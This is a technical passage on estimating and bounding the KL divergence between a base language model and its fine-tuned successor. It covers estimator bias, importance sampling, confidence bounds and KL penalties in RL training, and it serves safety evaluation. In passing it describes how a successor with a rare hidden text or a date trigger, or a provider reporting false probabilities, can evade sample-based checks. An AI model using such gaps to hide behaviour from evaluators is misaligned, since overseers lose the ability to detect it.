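On whole outputs, k3 falls below k1 by 1 minus the sample's average r. Because r is never negative, this shortfall is at most one nat, as it is with outputs that the successor drops entirely. The shortfall shows roughly how much of the base's probability lies on outputs that the sample missed.

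In the film-review tests on GPT-2, the gaps were within this limit. k3 was 0.48 nats below k1 for Amini and colleagues, and 0.22 nats below it when Re and colleagues repeated the test. The sampled values of r must therefore have averaged 0.52 in the first test and 0.78 in the second, instead of 1.

A sample that misses the largest values of r also underestimates the standard deviation, so the gap of 0.48 nats may be less significant than it looks. Using the standard deviation that Amini and colleagues measured, the gap is about 12 standard errors, which seems to rule out chance and support their explanation, numerical instability. But in the Gaussian example with the same divergence, the true standard deviation of k3 is about 860 nats. An average over all two million of their samples would then have a standard error of 0.6 nats, and chance could easily produce a gap of 0.48.

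Missed outputs therefore look like the better explanation, although this is an inference from the published averages, not a finding of either paper. Two details support it. Amini and colleagues say the extreme values often come from negative reviews, which the model often wrote before fine-tuning and rarely writes now. Re and colleagues still found a gap using 32-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors should be small. Samples from the base could settle the question. If missed outputs explain the gap of 0.48, about half of the base's reviews should have values of r larger than almost any in the successor's sample.

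A limit on the log-ratio, like the one in verl, could also produce such a gap. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) describes such limits as common. For example, a limit of 5 in either direction would cap r at 148, removing the larger values that bring its average up to 1.

### Estimating from the base's samples

An evaluator may not want to let the successor act, for instance if it is an agent that could do damage, and may already have a large collection of the base's outputs. The divergence can also be written as an average over those:

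KL(π‖π₀) = the average, over outputs y from π₀, of w(y) · log w(y), where w = π/π₀.

Importance sampling uses the weight w to correct for drawing the outputs from a model other than the successor. It requires the successor's probability for each text, but no samples from the successor.

The drawback of reweighting is that it needs about e^KL samples when the log-ratios of the successor's outputs lie close to their average, as Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. A typical output of the successor then has a log-ratio near the KL divergence, so the base produces it about e^KL times less often than the successor does. With far fewer than e^KL samples, a collection drawn from the base contains almost nothing that the successor would typically write.

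At 6.76 nats, the divergence in the film-review test, the rule gives about 860 samples for each prompt. At 10 nats it gives 22,000, and at 100 nats about 10⁴³. The numbers get this large because the texts are long. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains that small changes at each token can multiply until a few samples dominate the average.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove the rule in both directions. With e^(KL+t) samples, the expected error in estimating the successor's average of some quantity is at most

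(root-mean-square of the quantity) × [e^(−t/4) + 2 · √(probability that L > KL + t/2)],

where the root-mean-square and the probability are both taken under the successor. With only e^(KL−t) samples, even the average weight, whose true value is 1, is likely to be well below 1. The first term in the brackets shrinks slowly. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates it as an error that falls with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make their error bounds tight, and actual errors can be smaller.

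The rule seems to be a useful guide for language models. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested samplers meant to draw only outputs in which a model shows a given behaviour. It reweighted their samples to estimate how often the model shows that behaviour. The size of the error in these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.90 with a capped KL divergence between the target distribution and the sampler's.

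### When e^KL samples are not enough

The rule fails for the hidden text. The divergence is 0.992 nats, so e^KL is only 2.7, but the base would write the text about once in 10⁴³⁴ outputs. A sample from the successor misses the text 37% of the time. A sample from the base practically always misses it, and the estimate is then −0.001 nats.

The theorem still holds here, because reweighting works for most other questions about this successor. For example, a thousand base outputs would give an accurate estimate of its average text length, unless the hidden text is enormously long. But the divergence is the average of L, and one extreme value raises the root-mean-square of L to 31 nats. The error bound for L therefore stays near 2 nats for any sample anyone could collect.

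Beh and colleagues replace the e^KL rule of thumb with an exact condition. In a series of problems where the distributions change as the sample grows, the average weight settles at 1 exactly when the sample size becomes much larger than π/π₀ for nearly all of the successor's outputs. This condition depends on the whole distribution of the log-ratio, while the rule uses only its average. The two can disagree only because of the upper tail, since the lower tail changes the average so little.

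The disagreement can be large for ordinary successors too. In the repeated film-review test, single log-ratios had a mean of 6.7 nats and a standard deviation of 3.3. Judging by the mean, about 800 samples would be needed. But covering outputs two standard deviations above the mean would take well over 600,000, because such an output is about 600,000 times as likely under the successor as under the base.

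### Checks that a missing tail can pass

Chatterjee and Diaconis also show that the usual test of whether a reweighted estimate has settled, a small estimated variance, is unsound. In one example, equivalent to rows of 100 coin flips, the base flips a fair coin and the successor flips one that lands heads 70% of the time, which gives a divergence of 8.2 nats. About 84% of the successor's rows have more than 65 heads, but only about one in 1,000 of the base's rows do. The average weight in a sample of 1,000 base rows is therefore usually far below its expected value of 1. In their simulation of up to a million rows, the estimated standard error was small throughout and misleading about the actual error.

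They prove that this is a general problem. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every pair of distributions, at which the estimated variance will probably be below that tolerance. A valid test would need more samples when the distributions are further apart. Their proof is only of conceptual interest, since the sample size it gives for a tolerance of 0.1 is about 10³⁰³.

They suggest instead checking the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples. If the share is tiny, no single output dominates. They also describe a case where this test fails. Suppose the base picks evenly among a million outputs, while the successor picks one particular output half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the rest. A sample of 10,000 base outputs has a 99% chance of missing the successor's preferred output. If it does, every weight is ½ and the largest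 has a share of one in 10,000, which looks ideal. The divergence is 6.2 nats, so the sample size under the e^KL rule is 500, but the estimate won't settle until the sample is much larger than a million. A handful of outputs sampled from the successor would almost certainly include the preferred one.

In that case the average weight reveals the problem, because it is ½ instead of 1. With the hidden text, the average weight is 0.999, which is too close to 1 to reveal the problem. The effective sample size, a common measure of how many samples really contribute to a weighted average, would not reveal it either. It is highest when all the weights are equal, as they are for 1,000 base outputs without the hidden text, so it would be 1,000.

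Chatterjee and Diaconis expect that estimating the divergence first and then checking that the sample is larger than e^KL will also fail, because the check relies on the same sample it is supposed to test. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) studies an estimator for which the sample always passes this check. The estimator first scales the weights of N base samples to add up to 1. Its estimate can never exceed log N, so e raised to the estimate can never exceed N. With 1,000 samples, the highest possible estimate is 6.9 nats, however far the successor has moved from the base.

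Phan and colleagues also prove that, at any sample size, this estimator's average is never as much as log 2 (0.69 nats) above the true divergence. Their numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is nearer 0.15 nats. There is no limit to how far the average can fall below the true divergence.

Sampling from the successor is less sensitive to moderately heavy tails than reweighting is, because k1 averages the logarithm of the ratio rather than the ratio itself. Cho and Xu describe the upper tail of the weights with an index k, where a weight w exceeds x with probability roughly x^(−1/k) under the base. The weights have infinite variance if k is above ½. But under the successor, the log-ratio exceeds t with probability roughly e^(−(1/k − 1)t), so k1 has finite variance for any k below 1. An evaluator can estimate k by fitting a curve to the largest weights in a sample. This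 fit can't detect the hidden text either, because all the weights are equal in a sample that doesn't contain it.

### Log-ratios measured in recent models

*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) collected the log-ratios of whole outputs between successive versions of a model during RL training. The log-ratios were very close to normally distributed within two standard deviations of the mean, with slightly heavier tails beyond. This supports using Gaussian formulas for typical outputs of two close models. Published measurements provide less information about the upper tail, and a behaviour that appears once in a thousand outputs could lie well beyond two standard deviations.

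For reasoning models, the change is concentrated in a few tokens. The Qwen Pilot Team's *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two successors trained by RL, using the successors' responses to competition mathematics problems. The next-token distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for one successor and more than 98% for the other. On average, the differences were largest near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end.

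That study used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The team chose it partly to stop extreme values from dominating, so it isn't suited to finding them. At the position where the hidden text begins, the divergence would be about 0.0003 nats, almost regardless of whether the base gave the opening token a probability of e⁻²⁰ or e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The study also mostly left out each distribution's least likely tokens, which could exclude the opening token altogether.

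Agents that act over many turns can build up very large log-ratios. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared a model before and after RL on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The base gave the successor's single actions an average log-probability of −12.2, not far below the −10.3 it gave its own. But over whole successful runs, including the written reasoning, the log-ratio reached about 228 nats. At that divergence, reweighting runs from the base would take about 10⁹⁹ runs.

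The figure of 228 is probably not an exact measure in nats, because a companion figure is implausibly high. Zhu and colleagues report an average log-ratio of about 26 for the base's own successful runs. If a fraction s of the base's runs succeed, their average log-ratio can't exceed log(1/s), by the reverse of the argument that limits the lower tail. An average of 26 would therefore mean that the base succeeds at most once in 200 billion runs, so there would have been no successful runs to score. The base's log-probabilities probably don't describe the distribution that produced its runs, perhaps because the sampling settings favoured likely tokens and the scoring ignored this. The gap between 228 and 26 still suggests a very large divergence.

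Small samples also hide variation at single tokens. *REVO* (2026) sampled a few candidate tokens at each position to estimate how much the KL signal between two models varies there. Many estimates were exactly zero, and the rest spanned several orders of magnitude with a long right tail. *REVO* warns that a zero doesn't show that there is no variation, since the sampled candidates may all have given the same value. The zero standard error in the hidden-text example is the same problem at the level of whole samples.

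Some extreme values are numerical errors. Training and text generation often use different programs, which can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the difference in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), on about 12 million tokens for each of two models. The largest difference was 2.13 in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, the largest was 19.38, and one token in a thousand was off by more than 2. For an unlikely token, the log-odds are almost the same as the log-probability, so a difference of 19 could make it look as if the successor had made the token about 200 million times as likely. An evaluator who finds a huge log-ratio should therefore recompute it using the same program for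 both models.

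## Can a finite sample give a confidence bound on the divergence?

A finite sample can give a lower confidence bound on the successor's KL divergence from its base. It can give an upper bound only if the evaluator already knows a limit on how extreme the rare outputs can be. A safety case needs an upper bound, so it needs such a limit no matter how many outputs the evaluator draws.

A distribution-free lower bound holds at its stated confidence level whatever the two distributions are. Its size depends mainly on whether the evaluator can read the base's log-probabilities. If the evaluator can only sample from the base, a valid distribution-free lower bound will rarely exceed ln N, where N is the number of samples.

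### A lower bound from clipped log-ratios

Suppose the evaluator can read both models' log-probabilities. Replacing every log-ratio above some cap c with c can only lower the average, so the average capped log-ratio is at most the divergence. The usual confidence formulas also require a floor, so the evaluator replaces every log-ratio below −b with −b. This raises the average, but by at most e^(−b), because a log-ratio falls below −t with probability at most e^(−t). Therefore

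KL(π‖π₀) ≥ (average of L clipped to between −b and c) − e^(−b).

The clipped values lie in a known range of width b + c, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, state it for N independent values between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean exceeds the sample average by no more than

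√(ln(1/δ) / 2N),

and the same margin holds in the other direction. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 10,000 samples the margin is then 0.0122 times the width of the range.

In the repeated film-review test, individual log-ratios had a mean of 6.7 nats and a standard deviation of 3.3. Suppose an evaluator drew 10,000 outputs whose log-ratios had the same mean and standard deviation, then clipped the log-ratios at −10 and 20. The range would be 30 nats wide and the margin 0.37 nats. If clipping hardly changed the average, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that the successor is at least 6.3 nats from the base.

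Hoeffding's formula assumes the largest variance the range allows. Maurer and Pontil's own formula, an empirical Bernstein bound, uses the variance V of the sample instead:

√(2V · ln(2/δ) / N) + 7 · ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1)).

This again assumes values between 0 and 1, and a wider range multiplies the second term. In the film-review example, the margin shrinks to 0.12 nats and the lower bound rises to about 6.6.

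The evaluator has to choose b and c before seeing the sample, or from a separate pilot sample. Raising the cap discards less of the divergence but widens the margin. For the successor with the hidden improbable text, a sample without that text would give a lower bound slightly below zero, which is true but uninformative.

Other quantities also allow confidence statements in only one direction. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, gives the number of peaks in a distribution as an example. Data can show with 95% confidence that there are at least three peaks, but not that there are at most three, because another peak may be too small to notice. Similarly, a behaviour too rare to notice can add any amount to the divergence.

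### Why no sample gives an upper bound

A successor identical to its base has a divergence of zero. Suppose it writes a certain opening once in a million outputs, and is then altered so that it always follows that opening with one particular text, so long that the base gives that text a probability of e^(−1,000,000,000) after the same opening. The altered successor's divergence is a millionth of a billion nats, or 1,000 nats.

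An evaluator draws a sample of 10,000 outputs from one of the two successors. In 99% of such samples, the opening never appears. The two successors then assign the same probability to each sampled output and have the same next-token distributions at every prefix the evaluator visits, so no formula based on the sample, including k1 and the next-token estimator, can distinguish them.

Suppose a rule computes an upper bound from samples, and the bound is correct at least 95% of the time for every successor. For the altered successor, the rule can return less than 1,000 nats in at most 5% of samples. For the original, it can do so in at most about 6%, because samples from the two differ only in the 1% of cases where the opening appears. So the rule must return 1,000 nats or more at least 94% of the time even when nothing has changed. A less likely continuation lets us replace 1,000 with any finite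 number, and a rarer opening brings the 94% as close to 95% as we like. A valid rule must therefore return infinity at least 95% of the time for every successor.

Statisticians call this a two-point argument because it relies on two distributions that no one can tell apart using the data. Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved a general result of this kind in 1956. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, lists their three conditions on the family of distributions: every distribution in the family has a finite mean, every number is the mean of at least one of them, and every mixture of two of them is also in the family.

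Under these conditions, if a test of whether the mean is zero raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, it also detects a nonzero mean at most 5% of the time, however large the mean and the sample are. A rule that always returns a finite upper limit for the mean has a guaranteed coverage of zero, because for any percentage above zero, however small, there is some distribution for which the limit is right less often than that.

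Log-ratios don't quite meet the second condition, since their mean can't be negative. Chen considers a closer case, upper bounds on the mean of values that are never negative, such as next-token estimates. The altered-successor example applies directly to log-ratios.

Assuming that the log-ratios have a finite variance doesn't help, because the distributions with finite variance also meet Bahadur and Savage's conditions. For each of them, the textbook rule of adding 1.645 standard errors becomes accurate as the sample grows, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them. A known upper bound on the standard deviation would help. If the evaluator knew that it was at most 3.3 nats, Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the variance, would give a margin of 0.14 nats from 10,000 samples. But the sample can't provide such a bound. The altered successor's log-ratios have a standard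 deviation of a million nats, yet in 99% of samples the evaluator would measure it as zero.

### How much a known limit helps

Now assume that every output has 1,000 tokens and that the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions never exceeds 20 nats at any position. A later section covers ways to impose such a limit. The next-token estimate from each output then lies between 0 and 20,000 nats. With 10,000 outputs and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's margin is

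20,000 × √(ln 20 / 20,000) = 20,000 × 0.01224 = 245 nats.

The empirical Bernstein margin is smaller. Even if all 10,000 estimates are identical, so that V is zero, the second term remains:

20,000 × 7 · ln 40 / (3 × 9,999) = 20,000 × 0.000861 = 17 nats.

Nearly all of the margin comes from what unsampled outputs might contain, and ordinary variation between outputs adds little. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 2 nats, the first term would add only 0.05 nats.

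Better formulas exist. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) calculates that Maurer and Pontil's interval is about 11% longer than necessary in large samples at this confidence level, because of how their proof divides the 5% between two possible errors. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) studies a newer family of intervals by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, who calculate how much money a gambler could have made by betting against each possible mean.

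When every estimate is zero, we can work out the best possible bound. *A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction* (2026) uses a bound that first expresses the values as fractions of their range. If q is the sample average, the upper bound is the largest p for which

q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ ln(1/δ) / N.

With q = 0, the left side is −log(1 − p), so p is 0.0003 and the bound is 0.0003 × 20,000 = 6 nats. No valid rule can give a smaller bound for this sample. Suppose a successor uses one opening in just under 0.03% of its outputs and diverges by 20 nats per token after it. Its divergence would be almost 6 nats, but more than 5% of samples would contain only zeros.

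| Formula | Margin with 10,000 outputs, all estimates zero | Outputs needed for a margin of 0.082 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 245 nats | 89 billion |
| Empirical Bernstein | 17 nats | 2.1 million |
| Best possible | 6 nats | 730,000 |

The last column uses 0.082 nats, the bound that would keep an event with a base probability of one in a million below 1% under the successor. A bound of 6 nats would allow the successor to produce that event 48% of the time.

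The best possible margin follows the 3/N rule. If an event doesn't occur in N independent samples, its probability is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence, because an event with probability 3/N is missing from about 5% of sets of N samples. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the exact requirement for certifying that a rate is below α with confidence 1 − δ, which is more than ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − α)) samples without a failure. For a rate of one in a thousand at 95% confidence, that is 2,995 samples.

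For events, the 3/N rule gives much better guarantees than a bound on the divergence does. Suppose none of 10,000 outputs has a log-ratio above 5, a threshold the evaluator chose beforehand. With 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of the successor's outputs have a log-ratio that high. All its other outputs are at most e⁵ times as likely as under the base, so for any event

probability under the successor ≤ e⁵ × (probability under the base) + 0.03%.

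For a one-in-a-million event, this bound is 0.045%, whereas knowing that the divergence is exactly 5 nats gives a bound of 41%. It requires no limit on the tail, and the evaluator doesn't need to be able to recognize the event. But the bound can't fall below 3/N, and it doesn't limit how bad the remaining 0.03% of outputs might be. It also helps little when the models are far apart, because typical log-ratios are then large.

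All these formulas assume a single successor and a sample size fixed in advance. If a developer computes bounds for 100 versions of a model and deploys the one with the lowest, Maurer and Pontil's version for several candidates replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(200/δ), which raises the margin from 17 nats to 39. An evaluator who keeps sampling until the bound looks good has not fixed the sample size in advance, but can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability.

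### When the evaluator can only sample from the base

So far the evaluator could read the base's probability for each output. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, study the case where the evaluator cannot. Their evaluator knows the first distribution in the KL divergence completely, which for KL(π‖π₀) is the successor, but has only N samples from the second, the base. This might happen when an evaluator has fine-tuned a copy of a model whose original is now available only through a text interface.

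They prove that a distribution-free lower bound can hardly ever exceed ln N. The proof mixes a little of the successor into the base:

mixture = (1 − 1/N) · π₀ + (1/N) · π.

The mixture gives every output at least 1/N of the probability that the successor gives it, so the successor's KL divergence from the mixture is at most ln N.

We could draw N outputs from the mixture by independently taking each one from the successor with probability 1/N and from the base otherwise. The chance that every output comes from the base is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4 for N of 2 or more. When that happens, the sample is an ordinary sample from the base.

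If a rule returned lower bounds above ln N in more than 20% of samples from the base, it would also do so in more than 5% of samples from the mixture, where such bounds are false. A rule valid at 95% confidence therefore returns a bound of at most ln N in at least 80% of samples, whatever the true divergence. At 99% confidence, it does so in at least 96% of samples.

The largest divergence an evaluator can certify is 9.2 nats with 10,000 samples and 13.8 nats with a million. Certifying that a successor had moved by 100 nats would take about 10⁴³ samples from the base. The same limit applies when the evaluator has samples from both models but no probabilities, because the evaluator then knows even less.

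McAllester and Stratos were responding to a popular way of estimating divergences from samples, which uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any bounded function f of the output,

KL(π‖π₀) ≥ (average of f under π) − log(average of e^f under π₀).

A neural network learns an f that makes the right side large. In the best case, f equals some large F on every output sampled from the successor and 0 on every output sampled from the base, and the estimate is F. But f could also equal F on other outputs with a total probability of 1/N under the base, and the base's sample could easily have missed them. Those outputs alone would raise the average of e^f to e^F/N, which reduces the right side to at most ln N. A 2018 paper on this method claimed that accurate estimates need only a polynomial number of samples. McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to an error in the paper's proof, which applied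 Hoeffding's inequality with the range of f instead of the range of e^f.

The ln N limit depends on the samples coming from the base. Lower bounds can exceed it if the evaluator can read the base's probabilities, even if it can only sample from the successor. Suppose the base opens a text with a certain sentence with probability e^(−100), and the evaluator suspects that the successor does so much more often. If 500 of 1,000 sampled outputs open with the sentence, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the successor's rate is at least 46%. By the event bound, the divergence is then at least 0.46 × 100 − ln 2, or about 45 nats, well above ln 1,000, which is about 6.9. The evaluator can get this bound because it can read the probability e^(−100), which no sample from the base could establish.

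### How many samples would be enough?

*Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) shows that samples alone can't guarantee even an estimate that is usually close, which an evaluator might accept in place of a confidence bound. Every estimator has an infinite worst-case squared error for any number of samples from both distributions, even with only two possible outputs.

In their example, a successor produces each of two outputs, A and B, half the time. One possible base produces A with probability e^(−s), and another produces it with probability 1/(2s). If s is a million, the successor's divergence is about 500,000 nats from the first base and 6.6 nats from the second. In 10,000 samples, the first base would practically never produce A, and the second would have a 0.5% chance of producing it. With either base, the evaluator would almost always see 10,000 copies of B.

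Consistent estimation becomes possible if no output is more than R times as likely under the successor as under the base. Bu and colleagues find that, with k possible outputs, the best estimator needs many more than kR/ln k samples from the base and many more than both k/ln k and (ln R)² from the successor. For a classifier with 1,000 possible answers and R = 100, the thresholds are about 14,500 samples from the base and 145 from the successor, ignoring constant factors. For the 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, both thresholds are above 10⁹⁷.

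Knowing more about how the successor works can reduce these numbers. *Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences* (Rubenstein, Bousquet and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the evaluator can compute the second distribution and that the first is a mixture of known components. A model that reasons before it answers would fit these assumptions if the base answers directly. The evaluator can compute the successor's distribution over answers given any one line of reasoning, and the successor's overall distribution is the average over all lines of reasoning. The estimator samples N lines of reasoning, averages their answer distributions, and computes the average's divergence from the base.

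This estimate is too high on average, by an amount that shrinks as N grows. A single estimate isn't a reliable upper bound, though, because it can be far too low if a rare line of reasoning leads to an extraordinary answer. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the estimate stays close to its average with high probability, but they assume a limit on how far any component can be from the base. An upper bound again requires a limit on the tail.

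### When the reported probabilities aren't the sampler's own

An evaluator may be reading log-probabilities that don't belong to the distribution that produced the outputs. Besides the sampling settings and software differences described earlier, the cause could be a provider that serves a different model from the one it claims. Call the distribution that produced the outputs the sampler. In October 2026, Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, analysed the quantity that such an evaluator estimates. The average reported log-ratio over the sampler's outputs equals

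KL(sampler‖base) − KL(sampler‖reported successor).

The subtracted term is zero if the reported probabilities are accurate. Otherwise the average understates how far the sampler is from the base.

Their first theorem lets the evaluator look up any probability under the reported successor and the base, but gives only N samples from the sampler. Take any distribution-free confidence interval for the average log-ratio that is valid at level 1 − δ. In at least 1 − 8δ of samples, its width is at least

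[KL(reported successor‖base) + KL(base‖reported successor)] / N.

The proof moves the sampler 1/N of the way towards the reported successor or towards the base. Samples rarely reveal such a small move, so a valid interval must include the averages that both moves would produce. With 10,000 samples and both divergences at 6.7 nats, the minimum width is only 0.0013 nats. Amalanshu and colleagues call the bound weak and expect practical intervals to be much wider. If the reported log-ratios have no upper limit, the two-point argument applies here too, and a valid interval hardly ever has a finite upper end.

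Inaccurate reports undermine upper bounds most. If the reported probabilities are the base's own, every log-ratio and every next-token divergence calculated from them is zero, whatever the sampler does. The reported distributions would satisfy the limit of 20 nats per position, and the evaluator would calculate an upper bound of 6 nats, but the sampler's real divergence could be anything. The same problem affects the calculation that combined the 3/N rule with a threshold on the log-ratio.

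The clipped lower bound still holds if the sampler's distribution differs from the reported successor's. The proof uses the clipped reported log-ratio as f in the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, with the sampler in place of π. The reported probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average of e^f under the base is at most 1 + e^(−b), and the log of that is less than e^(−b). The same formula as before is therefore a lower bound on the sampler's own divergence, and it requires accurate log-probabilities only from the base. The next-token estimator and k3 can overstate that divergence. If the sampler is the base and the reported successor is some other model, both are positive on average even though the sampler's divergence is zero.

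The theorems on the limits of sampling don't contradict the clipped bound. The theorem on interval width applies to two-sided intervals, and the clipped bound is only a lower bound. McAllester and Stratos's proof relies on an evaluator who wouldn't detect a little of the successor mixed into the base. An evaluator who reads the base's log-probabilities would detect it, because the mixing would cap every log-ratio at ln N.

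Amalanshu and colleagues also consider an evaluator who knows the sampler and has samples from the two distributions in the ratio. Someone trying to find out which of two text-only models a known successor is closer to would be in this situation. The theorem for this case gives a minimum width equal to the sum of the successor's two divergences divided by the larger of the two sample sizes. If the successor is 100 nats from each model, the minimum width is only 0.02 nats with 10,000 samples from each.

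When the evaluator samples the two text-only models, the interval also has a far larger minimum width, equal to the sum of the two divergences minus 2 ln N, or 182 nats in the example. McAllester and Stratos's mixing argument proves this when applied to each of the two models in turn. The paper instead states the minimum for an evaluator who knows the two distributions and samples the third, where it can't hold in general. If the two known distributions are the same, the average log-ratio is always zero and the interval needs no width.

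In one experiment, Amalanshu and colleagues estimated average log-ratios between three-dimensional Gaussians by subtracting one learned KL estimate from another. When the two Gaussians in the ratio were about 9 nats or more apart, raising the number of samples from 1,024 to 8,192 hardly reduced the errors.

### Sampling prompts as well as outputs

Everything so far applies to one prompt. To learn about a successor's behaviour in use, the evaluator also has to sample prompts, and the average over them can hide extreme values in the same way. We can treat each prompt and its output as a single draw. If both models receive the same prompts, the divergence between their distributions over these pairs is the average divergence per prompt. The earlier results therefore apply to this average too, including that a sample can't give an upper bound unless the tail is limited.

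A lemma that McAllester and Stratos use in their proof shows how easily a sample misses rare prompts. If one in every N prompts that users send is of a certain kind, a test with N random prompts has at least a 25% chance of containing none of that kind. For large N, the chance is about 37%.

The film-review tests used 512 prompts. By the 3/N rule, about 0.6% of prompts could behave completely differently without appearing in such a test. If the limit per output were 20,000 nats, those prompts could raise the average by as much as 117 nats. Drawing 4,000 continuations of each prompt doesn't reduce this figure, because N is the number of different prompts.

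An evaluator who wants the overall average should therefore use a new prompt for every output. For a fixed total number of outputs, this also gives the smallest standard error. But one output per prompt reveals little about any single prompt, so the best plan depends on the question:

| Test, with no bad output found | What it shows with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 prompts, one output each | Fewer than about 3 in a million outputs are bad overall |
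| 1,000 prompts, 1,000 outputs each | Fewer than about 0.3% of prompts lead to a bad output more than 1% of the time |

Both tests use a million outputs. The million-prompt test doesn't rule out that two prompts in a million lead to a bad output every time, and the other test doesn't rule out two in a thousand. To show that fewer than one prompt in a million always leads to a bad output, the evaluator would need about 3 million different prompts.

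The 3/N rule also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. A user who discovers a prompt that triggers bad behaviour can send it repeatedly, making a one-in-a-million prompt common. An agent's later prompts depend partly on its own earlier actions, so a successor that acts differently from the base will also receive different prompts. No sample of today's prompts can reveal a successor that copies the base until it sees something new, such as a date in 2028.

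## What happens when the estimate is used to train the successor?

Training on an estimate of the divergence can penalize a different quantity, even when the estimate is unbiased. The KL values logged by training code also contain errors, most of which make the successor look closer to its base than it is.

### Why an unbiased estimate can have a biased gradient

Training changes a network's weights in the direction that lowers a quantity called the loss. The gradient gives that direction, because it is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Write k(y) for an unbiased per-sample estimator such as k1 or k3. The divergence is the sum of π(y) · k(y) over all outputs, and both factors depend on the weights. By the product rule,

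gradient of KL = average of ∇k(y) + average of k(y) · ∇log π(y),

where ∇ stands for the gradient and both averages are over the successor's outputs. The first term comes from changes in the value that the formula gives each output. The second comes from changes in how often the successor produces each output.

Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that many training programs leave out the second term. These programs average k over the sampled outputs, add the result to the loss and use automatic differentiation, which treats the sampled outputs as fixed and so finds only the first term.

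For k1 the first term is zero. Since k1 is log π(y) − log π₀(y) and the base doesn't change, ∇k1 is just ∇log π(y). Its average is

Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A k1 penalty in the loss therefore adds noise to training but on average does nothing to keep the successor near its base, however heavily the developer weights it. All of the gradient is in the second term. Training does include that term if the developer subtracts k1 from the reward instead, because RL already multiplies each output's reward by ∇log π(y).

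The k2 estimate is biased and can be well above or below the divergence, but it works in the loss because its gradient is right. The derivative of ½ · (log r)² is the log-ratio times ∇log π(y), which is the second term for k1.

### What k3 penalizes

GRPO puts k3 in the loss. The −log r in k3 contributes nothing on average, for the same reason as k1. What remains is the gradient of r, which is −r · ∇log π(y), and its average is

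−Σ π(y) · [π₀(y)/π(y)] · ∇log π(y) = −Σ π₀(y) · ∇log π(y).

This is the gradient of KL(π₀‖π), the reverse divergence. Tang and Munos note that the whole restraining effect comes from the control variate r − 1, which Schulman added only to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by λ makes the penalty λ times as strong, so the penalty disappears when λ = 0.

The three-output example shows how much this matters. A network scores each output and converts the scores into probabilities. Each entry below is how fast the penalty rises as that output's score increases, so training lowers the scores of outputs with positive entries and raises the scores of those with negative entries.

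| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss (correct) | −0.31 | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | −0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.12 |

The successor produces output C four times as often as the base does. Using k3 in the loss lowers C's probability about 70% as strongly as the correct gradient does. Using k3 in the reward lowers it less than 30% as strongly, because the average gradient is then the gradient of KL(π‖π₀) minus the gradient of KL(π₀‖π), and these two gradients largely cancel.

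k3 in the reward can even drive the successor away from the base. Take the earlier example of a phrase that begins half of the base's answers but only one in 10,000 of the successor's. When the successor does write the phrase, k3 is about 4,990. With a penalty weight β of 0.05, that answer loses about 250 points of reward, in a task where a correct answer might earn 1. Training then makes the phrase rarer still, although writing it more often would bring the successor closer to the base.

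k3 in the loss has the right sign, but it protects the wrong things. Tang and Munos give the policies that each penalty would produce if training found the exact optimum. With the correct penalty, each output's probability is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(reward/β). With the reverse divergence it is β · π₀(y) / (c − reward), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose one answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the base gives that answer a probability of one in a million, and β is 0.1. The best policy gives the answer 2.2% of the time under the correct penalty and 90% of the time under the reverse divergence. The 90% figure stays the same however unlikely the answer is under the base. At a base probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the successor's KL divergence from its base would be 900 nats, while KL(π₀‖π) would be only 2.3 nats. Random sampling would never find such an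 unlikely answer, but if training reached it another way, such as through gradual changes, this penalty would do little to prevent the successor from favoring it.

### How much the wrong gradient matters in practice

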